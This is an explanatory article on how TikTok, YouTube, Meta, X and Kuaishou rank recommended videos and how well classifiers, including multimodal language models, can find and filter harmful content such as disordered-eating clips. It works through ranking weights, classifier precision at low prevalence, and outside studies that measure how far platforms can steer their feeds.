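# Filtering harmful content out of recommended video feeds, and what platforms' control over recommendations means for targeted restrictions

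## How does a feed choose videos, and where can a category be filtered out?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. On TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, it produces a personalised feed, a stream of videos picked using predictions based on the user's behaviour. Social media feeds now carry more recommended material and less from friends and followed accounts, according to *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The companies' software therefore determines much of what people watch.

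Steering capacity is a platform's ability to raise or lower the share of a kind of content in its feeds. Exclusion is a much stricter standard, because it means keeping out every item in a category. Many people infer the second ability from the first, reasoning that a company able to push videos at a child can also keep a class of videos, such as those about self-harm or extreme dieting, away from that child. Whether a company can do this reliably matters for targeted restrictions, which are rules that remove certain content or features for certain users and leave the rest of the service open. Some of these restrictions work only if the platform can find the content in question.

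### Upload and the first checks

Suppose a creator posts a thirty-second clip called "what I eat in a day" that shows them eating very little. On TikTok, software examines the clip before it goes live. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, lists keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio among the signals the software analyses. Some tools look for objects such as weapons. Others compare the clip with videos and sounds that previously broke the rules. The company has also started to use large language models, including some that process images.

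If the software finds no violation, the clip goes live. If it finds a possible violation, it removes the clip immediately when confidence is high, and otherwise human moderators review it. TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear-cut cases such as nudity, and a diet diary is rarely clear-cut. TikTok reports that over 96% of the videos its automated tools removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed them, but this figure doesn't count the videos the tools missed.

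Removal is the earliest and bluntest way for a platform to stop a category. The platform has to establish that the video breaks a rule that applies to everyone, and a mistaken removal takes the video away from adults as well as children. Platforms therefore have good reason to keep that rule narrow and use weaker measures for videos that don't break it. TikTok (2024), in guidelines it has since revised, banned videos that promote disordered eating, and it restricted some milder material to adults and kept it out of the main feed.

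A platform can keep a video out of the feed without deleting it by making it ineligible for recommendation. The video stays on the creator's profile, but the recommender system cannot select it. TikTok's filing lists disordered eating and body image, dangerous challenges and gambling among the subjects the company may treat this way. For most of these, the platform needs a label for the video's subject, and often a judgement about how the video treats it. Some eligibility rules need neither. For example, TikTok states in an introduction to its recommendation system that videos from account holders under 16 are never eligible, and it needs only the creator's age to apply that rule.

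Age restriction hides a video from younger viewers and leaves it up for adults. In its 2025 safety report to Singapore's media regulator, TikTok describes a scheme called Content Levels, which is meant to keep under-18s from seeing certain mature material, including graphic violence in fiction or news and detailed drug references. The platform has to know both what the video contains and how old the viewer is, and an error about either can defeat the restriction.

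With all of these measures, a video goes into the pool unless a check finds something wrong with it. With an allow-list, the platform instead builds the feed only from videos it has already approved. Reviewers can still misjudge a video, but no video reaches the feed without being assessed. The drawback is that the supply of videos can grow only as fast as the platform reviews them.

### Fetching and scoring

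Suppose the diet clip passes the checks and a 15-year-old opens the app. No system can run its most demanding model on every video, so recommendation happens in two stages. Candidate generation fetches thousands of possible videos, then ranking scores and orders them.

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, which mixes text posts with videos. X (2026) describes two sources of candidate posts in its notes to the May version: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a search across posts from everyone else. For the search, one model turns the user's characteristics and engagement history into a list of numbers, and another model does the same for each post. The system then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walkthrough of the August 2026 code whose author used AI to trace it, reports that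 the system fetches a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring them, and shows the user 35.

To rank the candidates, another model predicts what this particular user would do with each one. TikTok lists among its predictions the chance that a viewer will finish a video, skip it, like it, or spend a certain amount of time on it. Meta describes similar predictions for Facebook, such as how likely a user is to comment. X's formula for combining them is short:

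Score = Σ (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

The weights are fixed numbers that the company chooses. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights in the August code: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. The walkthrough adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. The table applies five of these weights to invented predictions for two videos competing for a place in the teenager's feed.

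| Prediction | Weight | Dance clip | Adds | Diet clip | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 s | 0.040 | 30 s | 0.120 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.087 | | 0.104 |

The diet clip ranks higher because the model predicts three times as much viewing, which outweighs the teenager being less likely to like it and twice as likely to reject it.

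The weights in X's formula multiply predictions about a single viewer, and the formula doesn't tally likes or reports. Some readers of X's code missed this and divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov explains that the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so without a huge weight it would barely affect the score. The weights also change often. By early December 2026, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. X's weights also don't apply to other companies' systems. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, stresses that no two systems are the same.

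Platforms can demote an item at the ranking stage by lowering its score so that it appears less often. Howard and colleagues note that services often do this to borderline content, meaning harmful material that comes close to breaking the rules without doing so. *Child Safety Online*, a paper from the Integrity Institute, an association of trust-and-safety professionals, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying the company's own research found that people engage more, on average, with content the closer it gets to the line, wherever the line is. A ranker that rewards engagement will therefore tend to promote borderline content unless the platform demotes it.

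To demote the diet clip, the platform again needs a label, or at least a score for how likely the clip is to belong to the category. If the platform halves the clip's ranking score, from 0.104 to 0.052, the dance clip ranks higher. But for another teenager, the model predicts ninety seconds of viewing, or three loops of the diet clip, and the clip scores 0.344. Half of that is 0.172, still twice the dance clip's score. Demotion is least effective for the viewers with the strongest predicted interest, who may be the ones the platform most wants to protect.

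### Matching without labels

Nothing in the table refers to food. TikTok gives a simple example of how a system can work without such information. If another user has engaged with two of the videos you engaged with, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third from that user's history. Suppose thousands of people who finish diet diaries also linger on a new clip. The system can send that clip to the next person with a similar history, even though no moderator or program has recorded what it shows. X has moved far toward this approach. According to its notes, the company eliminated every hand-engineered feature from its system and relies on a model that learns relevance from users' engagement.

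A behavioural signal is a record of what people did with a video. A content label is a statement about what is in it. Behavioural signals can be enough for a good prediction of who will watch, and they are a poor basis for a rule about subject matter, because people linger on a video for different reasons. The eSafety Commissioner gives the example of users who engage with material about recovering from an eating disorder and then receive recommendations for videos that promote disordered eating. The two kinds of video share an audience, so behaviour groups together what a safety rule has to separate. (Shared audiences can still help moderators decide where to look.)

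Real systems use both kinds of information. TikTok's predictions also draw on a video's hashtags, soundtrack and length, and X runs separate classifiers for spam and policy violations. Nobody has reacted to a new video yet, so the system has to rely almost entirely on its content. X's August code can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, to give it a first audience. Only checks on the content itself protect those first viewers.

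### Re-ordering, display and feedback

After scoring, platforms adjust the order for variety. TikTok swaps out top-ranked videos that are too alike, for instance because they use the same sound. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, with a minimum multiplier of 0.25. The platform needs to know only the sound or the author to make these adjustments.

A repetition limit, which caps how many items of one kind a user sees in a given period, can work the same way, but capping a topic requires labeling videos by topic. TikTok told the Singapore regulator that it tries to limit clusters of videos about dieting, extreme fitness and sadness, which may be harmless one at a time. Such a limit can still work with some labeling errors, whereas a rule that excludes a topic fails every time a video is missed. If one dieting video in five goes unlabeled, a teenager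 under the limit sees somewhat more of them than the company intended.

X runs its last check after ranking, so the system selects 50 posts even though it shows only 35. At this point, separate visibility rules can drop a post or put it behind a warning. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can be dropped from recommendations and still reach the author's followers.

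What the teenager then watches becomes part of the history used for the next round of predictions. TikTok offers users a "not interested" button and a filter for chosen words and hashtags, though the filter can only work on words that accompany the video. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports complaints that unwanted videos keep coming even after people skip them or press the button. TikTok may also send clips with many views for a further human review, but if reviewers remove a clip at that stage, a large audience has already seen it.

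### Measuring a filter

Most of these interventions depend on labels, and at this scale labeling usually starts with a classifier, a model that scores how well a video fits a category. The platform picks a threshold and acts on videos that score above it. Suppose it runs a classifier for harmful dieting content on 100 videos, 10 of which are actually harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
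| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 10%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 8 of 17, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, 9 of 90, or 10%.

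Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the classifier might flag 6 harmful videos and 2 harmless ones, which raises precision to 75% and cuts recall to 60%. X's stricter rules for strangers' posts include spam labels that it calls "high recall". The company accepts more false positives there because a user loses little when a stranger's harmless post is filtered out.

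Precision depends on prevalence as much as on the threshold. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, but only one video in a thousand is harmful, the classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful videos among 100,000 and also flags 9,990 harmless ones. Precision falls below 1%, even though the classifier has not changed.

Platforms can also measure prevalence as a share of views. Howard and colleagues call one such measure the violative view rate, the estimated percentage of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. The two measures can differ widely. In the table, 2 of the 83 unflagged videos are harmful, so a feed that picked from them at random would show a harmful one about once every forty videos. A personalised feed instead sends those two videos to the people whose histories suggest they will watch, so some users may see them repeatedly while most never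 do. This is why the Integrity Institute asks platforms to publish how exposure to violating content is spread across users, as well as the total.

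## How far can platforms steer what their feeds show?

Platforms have deliberately raised or lowered the share of some kinds of content in their feeds, and in a few cases outsiders have measured the result. Most of these cases concern politics or conspiracy theories, but a platform could use many of the same methods for dieting videos.

### YouTube and borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming that the earth is flat. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos. The affected videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to subscribers of the channels that posted them.

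The company needed labels to do this. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* describes how outside evaluators rated videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video and doctors judging some medical claims. YouTube built models from the evaluators' consensus and ran them on hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. By autumn 2019 it had made more than 30 changes. Using its own definition of the category, its own choice of measure and its own measurements, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time on such videos when the recommendation came from outside their subscriptions.

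In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tracked YouTube's recommendations from outside the company. They collected over eight million recommendations in 15 months, starting each day from the newest videos on more than a thousand news and information channels, and used their own classifier to estimate the share of recommended videos that promoted conspiracy theories. The share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019. When they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share rose again after May 2019. By February 2020, this weighted share was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the policy.

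YouTube's 70% and Faddoul and colleagues' 40% can both be right. YouTube counted minutes that real people watched, while Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations shown to a viewer with no history, in a category they had defined themselves. Their classifier had a precision of 78% and a recall of 86%, so their estimates of how common these recommendations were at any given time are rough. The trend over time would be less distorted if the classifier's error rates stayed steady.

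They also found few recommendations for videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had named in its announcement. Other conspiracy theories were still recommended regularly, but YouTube may have come fairly close to excluding these three, at least for a viewer who has no viewing history and starts from a news channel. YouTube later extended the policy to other countries, beginning with English-speaking ones.

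### YouTube's limits for teenagers

In autumn 2023, YouTube introduced a repetition limit for teenagers, aimed at videos that it considers harmless once but potentially harmful in quantity. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens* lists the three original categories:

- videos that compare physical features and idealise some types over others
- videos that idealise specific fitness levels or body weights
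- videos that feature social aggression, meaning intimidation and fights without physical contact

YouTube later added three more, which appear in its updated account, *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*:

- videos that portray teenagers as cruel and malicious, or encourage them to ridicule others
- videos that portray delinquency or negative behaviour
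- videos that include unrealistic or bad financial advice

A committee of outside specialists in child development and children's media, which YouTube set up in 2018, helped choose the categories. Its members argue that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after repeatedly seeing the same ideal.

The limit applies to videos that YouTube's other rules still let minors watch. Those rules already keep minors from some videos about eating disorders, such as personal accounts of behaviour a viewer could copy, and from some videos of physical fights. The limit depends on labels for the six categories and on knowing that the viewer is a teenager, and it doesn't try to block the first video of each kind.

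YouTube has published the categories of video it limits for teenagers and its reasons for limiting them. Neither account gives the number of videos a teenager can see before the limit applies, the period over which YouTube counts them, the accuracy of the labels, or how much teenagers' exposure changed. In 2019, YouTube did publish a figure for the change in exposure to borderline videos.

A single average would not show whose feeds had changed anyway. Suppose one teenager gets 2 body-weight videos in every hundred recommendations, another gets 30, and YouTube allows at most 5. The average drops by 78%, from 16 to 3.5, but all of the drop comes from the second teenager's feed. Perhaps a repetition limit should affect only the heaviest viewers, but only figures for those viewers would show whether YouTube's limit reduces what they see.

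### Politics at Meta

Meta reduced political content in its feeds for several years and then increased it again. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, give the company's account, with updates through 2025. Tests began in February 2021. For political posts, Meta gave less weight to predicted comments and shares and more weight to the chance that a user would react negatively. It applied the reduced weights worldwide in July 2022, and in April 2023 it said it was taking steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row.

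Internal documents describe an earlier, harsher policy at Meta. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in late 2021 Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's board chose the most drastic option they were offered, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Meta stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank these posts. According to The Washington Times (2023), an internal analysis warned of a "high and inefficient cost", and by summer 2022 Meta had settled on a more gradual approach.

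Meta said political content made up about 3% of what people see on Facebook but didn't publish how much it had cut that content. Two outside groups have estimated the cut. In one of the studies, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations. Reactions per post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the outlets didn't post less. A general decline of Facebook is an unlikely explanation, because reactions rose for 21 non-news pages, such as sports leagues and restaurant chains. Reactions are only a proxy for views, though, and news is not quite the same as politics.

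Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, used view counts, a more direct measure, to study 2.5 million posts from Italian politicians and a set of accounts he classes as extremist. Views per post for members of parliament who served throughout the period fell 72%, from about 53,000 to 15,000 at the lowest point. The drop began about ten months before Meta announced that the policy applied worldwide.

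The extremist accounts, by contrast, increased their total weekly reach. Their views per post fell modestly, but they posted so much more often that they more than made up for the loss. Demotion reduces the views each post gets, and a determined account can offset that by posting more.

The sources differ on which news outlets lost most. In the internal documents that Techdirt quotes, views fell more for publishers that Facebook rated as high quality than for less trusted ones, while Talaga and colleagues find that low-quality outlets lost the most reactions. Both may be accurate, because the documents concern the harsh early phase and the study covers several years. Either way, Meta got the broad reduction it wanted but had much less control over which outlets lost most.

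Meta changed course in January 2025. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reported that it would recommend more political content, using signals about what each person wanted. Talaga and colleagues found that average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193 around that time, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The Italian politicians recovered to 65% of their earlier reach. Donnelly's *Meta's Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs* found that publishers had regained almost none of their traffic. Undoing a ranking rule evidently doesn't restore the earlier feed, perhaps because users' histories and habits have changed.

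### Promotion at TikTok and ranking at X

A platform can also promote videos that its staff pick by hand. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok employees could "heat" a video by placing it in people's feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. Heated videos accounted for 1–2% of all daily views, according to an internal document quoted in Deseret News. TikTok replied, in a statement in TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*, that promoted videos make up about 0.002% of the videos in its main feed and that only a few people in the US can approve them there.

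One figure is a share of views and the other is a share of videos. If both described the same set of videos, a heated video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. That is enormous power over an individual video, and TikTok doesn't need a classifier to use it because an employee has already found the video.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while conservative posts appeared 20% more often and posts from political activists 27% more often.

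These numbers measure the ranking's effect but don't establish that anyone at X intended it, because ranking by engagement can change the mix of subjects without anyone meaning it to. X has since rebuilt much of that system, so the percentages describe it as it was in 2023.

The experiment also found that the algorithmic feed's effect can persist after users leave it. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed started following more accounts run by conservative activists. Those who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they kept getting posts from accounts they had already followed.

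### Re-ordering feeds from outside

Researchers can re-order a feed in the browser without the platform's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted X's feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.

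Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, 727 took part in the experiment that reduced exposure. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds for a week. That group saw 91.2% fewer such posts than the control group and ended the study feeling about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. In a survey of all the groups, about three-quarters of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X. The system worked on text and added about three seconds when the feed first loaded.

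In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, a study for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak asked whether YouTube itself would start recommending fewer harmful videos if a filter on the user's side kept steering the user away from them.

The experiment used simulated users, which are automated browsers with their own watch histories. Each one first watched about 100 videos, of which 0%, 25% or 50% were harmful, and then went through 30 rounds of receiving recommendations and picking one to watch. Some conditions had a filter that moved likely harmful videos to the bottom of the list (downranking), some had one that swapped them for random harmless videos (replacement), and the rest had no filter. Testing each combination on both YouTube's homepage and its "Up Next" list made 18 conditions of 1,000 simulated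 users each.

After 30 rounds, harmful videos made up 4.16% of YouTube's own recommendations with a filter and 4.70% without one, a relative drop of about 11%. These percentages describe YouTube's list before the filter altered it. What a user saw could be much cleaner, since replacement removed every video the classifier had flagged. The effect was clearest on the homepage, where the harmful share changed as follows, in percentage points:

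| Harmful share of training videos | No filter | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

Even the simulated users who had watched nothing harmful in training got more harmful recommendations over time. Downranking prevented about two-thirds of that increase, and replacement prevented less. Li and colleagues suspect that the random substitutes made it harder for YouTube to infer what the user liked.

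Several limitations call for caution about this result. When Li and colleagues looked separately at physical harm, sexual content and hate, neither method had a statistically significant effect on any of them. Their classifier read only titles and descriptions, and it both triggered the filter and measured the outcome. Harmful videos made up less than 5% of recommendations, so false positives could account for a fair part of both percentages. The simulated users also chose videos mainly by position in the list, which a teenager with a strong interest in dieting would not do.

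A third experiment, on the social network Bluesky, replaced the whole ranking. Northwestern University (2026) reports that researchers there assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the last demoted people who post very heavily and made toxic posts less likely to appear. This last feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

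### What steering costs

Even if platforms can steer their feeds, they may hold back because it costs them money. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less of it spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and wrote less toxic posts themselves. The experiment had 742 participants, according to a ProMarket article (2025) in which one of the researchers explains that platforms funded by advertising need to keep people's attention. Hostile material can help with that even when people find it unpleasant, and a separate survey experiment suggested that it makes them curious.

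Other tests found little or no drop in use. Piccardi and colleagues saw no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou found almost no loss of use in a live test. These results can be reconciled with those of tests that found a larger drop. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts down instead of hiding them, for only one week, and the hostile posts in their study drew no more engagement than other political posts. They acknowledge that a larger study might detect a small effect, which could cost a company a lot of money across a whole platform.

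Filtering out a rare category can't directly reduce viewing by much. YouTube said borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watch on the site, so removing all of it would reduce viewing by less than 1%, provided the viewers didn't leave. The filter's mistakes may reduce viewing more. Suppose harmful videos take up 0.5% of viewing, and only a tenth of the viewing time that the filter flags is actually harmful. To catch all of the harmful viewing, the platform would have to restrict 5% of viewing, 90% of it harmless. A company with a better classifier would give up less revenue for the same protection, which makes it hard to separate incentives from technical limits.

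There is still good evidence that incentives matter. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes an internal project in 2017 and 2018 that forced the company to reconsider how much it prioritised engagement. According to the headline, executives shut such efforts down. Incentives can also favour filtering, however. Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* points out that platforms remove spam, nudity, gore and harassment largely because even a little of them makes people use a product less.

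Meta has not always put engagement first in its handling of political content. Its demotions reduced use of Facebook, according to the report that Techdirt quotes, and the company accepted this for a time. Meta was able to keep political content down, but in 2025 it chose to stop. It didn't attribute the reversal to a technical failure. Zuckerberg said that people had once asked for less politics because it stressed them and were now asking for more.

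The same internal documents also record a technical problem. Most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation within it. Meta's researchers had long favoured ignoring predicted comments and shares, partly because this avoided using imprecise AI systems to demote posts. So Meta showed less civic content overall, including posts that people wanted to see. Incentives can explain why a company turns a broad category up or down, and on this evidence they explain more than technical limits do. But they don't explain why Meta could not remove only what people disliked.

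### Control over averages

The largest reduction in any of these cases is the 91.2% that Piccardi and colleagues achieved on X. Participants in their study viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6%, or about 17, were hostile before the intervention. A 91.2% cut leaves roughly one and a half a day, or about ten over the week of treatment. YouTube's 70% reduction left 30% of the viewing time in place, and the national total doesn't show who was still watching. These cases establish that a platform can make a kind of content much rarer or much more common in its feeds on average, but not that it can eliminate it for any particular user.

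## How accurately can software recognise harmful short videos?

A platform has to find dieting videos before it can demote, cap or exclude them, and moderators can't do that alone. TikTok removed about 184 million videos in the first three months of 2026, or about 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to IT-Online. That implies roughly 37 billion uploads, or around 400 million a day. Software took down 97% of the removed videos.

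Published test results for this software range from mediocre to excellent, depending largely on which videos were tested. One of the best is a precision of 97%, meaning that 97% of the videos the software flagged broke the platform's rules. In that test, 42% of all the videos broke the rules. If only 1% had, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 31%.

### How a classifier reads a video

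A multimodal model takes in images or video together with text and sometimes sound. It needs several of these to judge some clips. For example, a video with the harmless title "What I eat in a day" might show a black coffee and an apple, and the creator might reveal only in speech or on-screen text that this was all they ate that day.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM as Policy*, describe how KuaiMod, the system used by the Chinese platform Kuaishou, combines these sources. Software first samples frames from the video, transcribes the speech and extracts any text on the screen. A vision encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. The model then works through five steps:

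1. It describes the frames in words.
2. It checks the description, title, on-screen text and transcript for explicit violations.
3. It decides whether this is enough to assign a category.
4. If it isn't, the model looks at viewers' comments for signs of how the video affected them.
5. It chooses a final label and lists its reasons.

When Lu and colleagues trained a version without this sequence of steps, recall fell from 84.6% to 73.5%. But the comments exist only once people have watched the video, so they can't help a platform check it before anyone sees it.

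The model also analyses only some of a video's frames. If a system takes eight evenly spaced frames from a thirty-second clip, or one every 3.75 seconds, a two-second shot has a 47% chance of falling between them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVID*, a paper on a system built by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, acknowledge that the system may miss a violation visible in a single frame for this reason.

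Sound is another weak point, because many systems reduce it to a transcript. A transcript omits tone of voice, screams and background noise, and can make a joke look like a threat. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) used videos and live streams from TikTok to compare a model that received a transcript with one that received the audio itself. They scored both by PR-AUC, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores about the same as the prevalence of harmful content.

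Adding audio raised the score for sexual content from 0.447 to 0.554, on a set of about 45,500 items of which 12% were violations. For violence, where 8% of about 117,400 items were violations, the score rose from 0.559 to 0.580, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the gain came from retraining the rest of the model, since audio without that retraining reached only 0.488 for sexual content and 0.562 for violence. Ye and colleagues also compared two ways of training the model, and the version that made fewer transcription errors was worse at moderation in both categories.

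### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

Running a large multimodal model on every upload is expensive, so platforms can screen uploads with a cheaper model first. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe such a two-stage system at TikTok in *Filter-And-Refine*. They took the idea from recommender systems, where candidate generation selects a smaller set of items to rank.

The first stage, called the router, compares each new upload with "seed" videos that represent known kinds of violation. It turns the upload into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to the seeds. Uploads that resemble none of them skip the second stage, which takes more computing power. Staff can add seeds by hand, so the router can adapt to a new problem without retraining.

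The expensive stage, the ranker, is a language model with 7 billion parameters and an attached vision encoder. Wang and colleagues ask it whether the video breaks a rule and force it to answer with a single word, yes or no. They don't use the word itself. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, and they convert the scores for "yes" (*a*) and "no" (*b*) into a probability:

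Probability of a violation = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1, the probability of "yes" is 73%. TikTok can then set a threshold, as it would for any other classifier.

The test compared the software's decisions with trained annotators' labels on 50,000 videos. Wang and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The ranker's F1 was 61.3% at its best threshold, compared with 36.8% for a conventional classifier and 31.3% for the same kind of language model without training on moderation. This is a big improvement, but the ranker is still not very accurate. If its precision and recall were both 61.3%, it would miss almost four in ten violations, and almost four in ten of its flags would be wrong.

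The score also doesn't count harmful videos that the router discards, because the router drops 97.5% of traffic and all 50,000 test videos came from the remainder. If, for example, the router passed on 80% of harmful videos and the ranker caught 61% of those, the whole system would catch 49%. Wang and colleagues say the router aims for high recall and admit that it may miss violations, but they give no figure for its recall.

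On the other hand, the selection makes the test harder for the ranker, because the router has already removed most of the videos that are obviously fine. A model that scores 61.3% on this test may therefore be better than one that scores higher on an easier test.

TikTok also tried the system live on 12 kinds of violation. The number of videos it acted on rose by 41% on average (range 22% to 66%), and precision improved by 19%. Since both rose, the system caught many violations that the previous one had missed. The number it still missed is unknown, because a platform can only count the violations it finds.

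### Kuaishou's test

Lu and colleagues tested KuaiMod on 1,000 videos, of which 422 broke Kuaishou's rules and 578 did not. The model caught 357 of the 422, a recall of 84.6%. It wrongly flagged 11 of the 578, a false positive rate of 1.9%. Of its 368 flags, 97.0% were correct.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did the same task without special training. It caught 83.2% of the violations, almost as many as Kuaishou's model, but flagged 34.4% of the harmless videos. The main benefit of Kuaishou training its own model was therefore far fewer false positives. Lu and colleagues update the model daily with a few hundred cases in which its label conflicted with viewers' reactions and a person then decided the correct one.

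The way Lu and colleagues chose the test videos probably makes all of these models look more accurate than they are. The harmless videos came from a queue that Kuaishou's reviewers had marked as high quality. Nobody had reported any of them, and fewer than 0.1% of viewers had clicked "dislike". The violations came from videos with more than 30 reports, a dislike rate above 50%, or comments that were over 80% negative. Annotators then labelled the videos, and the researchers kept 1,000 with consistent labels.

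This process would include hardly any borderline videos. It would also leave out a diet diary whose audience likes it, because the diary would attract too few reports or dislikes to count as a violation, and reviewers would be unlikely to pick it as an example of high quality. A test built from complaints therefore contains few videos that harm people who enjoy watching them. In addition, 72 of the 422 violations concerned commercial rules or intellectual property, which have little to do with protecting children.

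Kuaishou also tested KuaiMod in two live experiments, in which it stopped promoting videos that the system judged to be violations. User reports fell by 24% in one of the company's apps and by 19% in its "Featured" feed, with almost no change in use. Users benefited, but the experiments covered only videos that people had already reported more than five times. Sorting through reported videos is much easier than finding harmful ones among new uploads. Withdrawing heavily reported videos from promotion also reduces reports fairly directly, so the drop doesn't measure the change in exposure to harmful content that nobody reports.

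### When harmful videos are rare

A short formula gives a classifier's precision at any prevalence. If *p* is the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then:

Precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The table applies KuaiMod's recall of 84.6% and false positive rate of 1.9% to 100,000 videos at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Harmful videos | Caught | Harmless videos flagged | Precision |
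|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.2% (Kuaishou's test) | 42,200 | 35,700 | 1,100 | 97% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 846 | 1,884 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 85 | 1,901 | 4% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the platform would flag more than twenty harmless videos for every harmful one. That prevalence is plausible, since TikTok's removals for all kinds of violation add up to about 0.5% of uploads, and a single category such as disordered eating is presumably a small part of that. The true prevalence could be higher, because removals don't include violations that TikTok missed or videos that are harmful to teenagers but within its rules.

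The figures in the table are also uncertain because the false positive rate is based on only 11 wrongly flagged videos. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.4%. At 1% prevalence, precision would then be between 20% and 47%. It could be even lower if Kuaishou's selection made the harmless videos unusually easy to recognise.

TikTok's own results show the same effect. *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports precision at a threshold that catches 90% of violations, using test sets in which half the videos are violations. The best models reached 98% precision for shocking and graphic content and 82% for sexually suggestive content. If only 1% of videos were violations, precision would drop to about 35% and 4% respectively. The 16-point gap on the balanced tests means roughly twelve times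 as many false positives for sexually suggestive content.

If 0.1% of videos were harmful, a classifier with KuaiMod's recall would have to flag no more than about one in 10,600 harmless videos to reach 90% precision. KuaiMod flagged one in 53. A test with 578 harmless videos is too small to show whether a model has reached the required rate.

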